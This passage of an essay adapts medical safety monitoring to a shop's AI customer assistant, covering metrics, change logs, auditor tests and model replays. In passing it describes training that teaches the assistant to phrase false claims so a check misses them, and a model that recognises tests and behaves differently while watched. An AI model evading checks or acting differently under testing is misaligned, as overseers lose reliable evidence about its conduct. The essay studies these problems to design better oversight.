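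The shop may later want to replace its human rudeness raters with an AI judge. Under the rule on overlapping methods, both would rate the same replies for three months. If the judge finds half as much rudeness as the humans do, the shop will learn this before the switch and won't mistake the drop in measured rudeness for an improvement in the replies.

The shop's plan bars silently dropping a metric because AI developers have a record of weakening their own commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a panel grading AI companies on safety found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The shop's 60 days of notice would have given critics time to object before those changes took effect, but would not have prevented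 them. To bind itself more tightly, a shop would have to give someone else a veto, as a medical device company does when it agrees on a change control plan with the FDA.

### Four objections

Open search is easy to fake. The shop could assign it to an employee who skims 200 conversations a week and never reports anything. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that audits can become rituals that produce documents but no assurance, and they hope their coverage measure will help prevent this. That seems optimistic, because the measure counts whether a test exists, and a test can exist even when the audit is a ritual.

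A better safeguard is to test the searcher. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that evaluators try their methods on a reference model known to have the flaw. The shop can do something similar by having an outsider add various faults to 20 conversations each month, mix them into the employee's reading, and publish how many the employee reports. If the employee catches 14, the detection rate is 70%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Six months at the same rate would narrow the range to about 61% to 78%. The test would reveal if the employee wasn't really searching, but it measures attention better than the ability to notice something new, because the outsider has to think of the faults.

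Readers can miss a change even when the change log is complete, because few people read old versions. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* examined 292 trials at German university hospitals and found that 161 (55%) had changed a primary outcome after the trial began. In 41 of the 292, the change was visible only in the registry entry's history. Changes are also often left unexplained. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found changed primary outcomes in 19 of 87 registry entries, and the publications justified only eight of the changes.

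The shop can make weakened limits easier to spot in its log by tracking few metrics, since twelve produce fewer changes than a hundred would. Each entry can state whether the change makes the limit easier or harder to meet, and a separate page can list only the changes that make it easier. Someone also has to read the log. Outsiders already do similar work for the large AI companies. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dashboard on which the group tracks changes to the companies' safety policies. No volunteer will do this for an online shop, so its auditor should compare the short list with the full log once a year.

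Confirmation takes time, and customers may suffer while the shop waits. Using stored conversations removes much of the delay, since two employees can check 400 claims in a few days. Some problems need new data, for example when the shop never recorded what it would have to check. For these, the plan needs a rule about when to act before the problem is confirmed.

The rule can come from comparing the harm of waiting when a suspicion is right with the harm of acting when it is wrong. Suppose confirming a suspicion about missing refunds would take four weeks. If the suspicion is right, 400 customers will go without $40 each in that time, a loss of $16,000. Approving refunds by hand takes two minutes each and would cost about $4,000 in wages over the four weeks. If hand approval would prevent the whole loss, the manager should start it as soon as the suspicion is more than 25% likely to be right.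 A suspicion can be that likely long before it is confirmed. The threshold is lower for more severe harm. A manager who suspects that the assistant is giving out customers' home addresses shouldn't wait for any statistics.

A manager could also abuse the power to act early by keeping a convenient restriction in place for years based on one complaint. Urgent measures therefore lapse after four weeks unless the manager renews them and gives reasons in the log.

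The hardest objection to answer is that the twelve published metrics can become targets for training. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings stopped being a good measure because they became a training target. The shop can tell its engineers how the metrics are defined but withhold the sampled conversations and the raters' scores. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* similarly recommends that independent bodies hold some test material under controlled access. Open search also gives some protection, because engineers can't train an assistant to hide a fault that hasn't been identified.

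That protection ends when the fault becomes a metric. The shop should train its assistant to stop making false claims, but the training may instead teach it to make them in words that the check doesn't recognise. So each fault that becomes a metric needs a second measure that training doesn't use. For false claims, it could be the share of customers who write again about the same request. If measured false claims fall by 80% but repeat messages don't fall, the metric has probably stopped working. A developer that controls both the training process and the monitoring data could still train on the second measure, and only an outsider with access to both could find out.

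### Where medicine is a poor guide

Much of this plan comes from medicine, and some of it suits AI models poorly. A tablet of rofecoxib contained the same compound in 2004 as when it went on sale, so doctors' reports were all about one product, and a heart risk that took 18 months to appear could still be detected. Few AI models stay the same for that long. If the shop's supplier replaces the model every two months, each version gets only two monthly checks, and there may never be enough evidence about any one version to reveal a slow or rare harm.

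The shop may not know that the model has changed. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that hospitals can't always tell when a vendor updates a model. A contract can require notice, and the shop can send the same 50 test requests every day to look for sudden differences. Updated vaccines are a closer comparison to an updated model than tablets are, because researchers ran new safety searches for the updated COVID-19 boosters instead of relying on results from the original doses.

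Kellogg and colleagues also question the habit of monitoring each use of a model separately, as one would monitor each drug. A hospital may use one language model to write discharge summaries, appointment notes and patient instructions. All three depend on the model's ability to summarise, so one weakness can affect them all. In an invented example, the model occasionally leaves out information in each task, and it becomes clear only from the combined reports that these omissions happen when the input is too long.

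Combining reports across tasks can make a problem much easier to detect. Suppose each of three tasks normally has four omissions a month and now has eight. A single task would have a count that high by chance about 5% of the time. The three together would reach 24 omissions, where 12 are normal, only about 0.15% of the time. But combining data can also hide a problem, as it did when the weekly vaccine tests averaged young men's myocarditis with everyone else's. The shop therefore has to combine figures across tasks that share a likely cause and also split them by groups that may differ, such as customers who write in Polish. This requires more tests, and the error budget has to cover them all.

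A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, whereas a drug acts the same way in a trial as in ordinary use. Trials hide who is taking what because patients and doctors react to being watched, but the drug itself does not. Adding more test questions doesn't solve this problem for models. If a model recognises the test once and behaves well from then on, 10,000 good answers are closer to one observation than to 10,000 independent ones. Good pre-release results therefore deserve less trust than a drug trial of the same size, and monitoring real use matters more.

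Independence is harder to achieve too. A drug's manufacturer doesn't control doctors' surgeries, and a doctor who suspects a side effect can report it directly to the authorities. An AI developer often controls both the product and nearly all the evidence about it. Lin and colleagues describe this problem for driverless cars. Waymo's record of 7.14 million driverless miles made it possible to compare its crashes with those of human drivers, which nobody could have done from public crash reports. But Waymo, which had the best data, also had the most to gain from a good result. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude such companies, because often nobody else could do the analysis. They recommend openness about definitions and methods, outside audits, and controlled access for researchers who want to repeat the work.

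In other respects AI developers are much better off than drug regulators. Besides counting its assistant's conversations, the shop can record which version of the model handled each one and what the model did in the order system. When an employee notices a new problem, the shop can search last year's conversations for it, whereas a regulator who learns of a new side effect can't go back and examine patients nobody examined at the time.

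The shop can also replay old cases. Before an update, it can have the old and new versions answer the same 1,000 stored customer requests, using a copy of the order system instead of the real one. If the old version makes 10 false claims and the new one makes 25, differences between customers can't explain the increase. Doctors can't give one patient two treatments at the same moment and compare the results, which is why they need large randomised trials.

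OpenAI had trouble with imitated tools in its replays. Replays also depend on records that the shop may have good reasons not to keep. If it deletes conversations after 30 days to protect customers' privacy, it can replay only the last month, and it can't tell when an older failure began.
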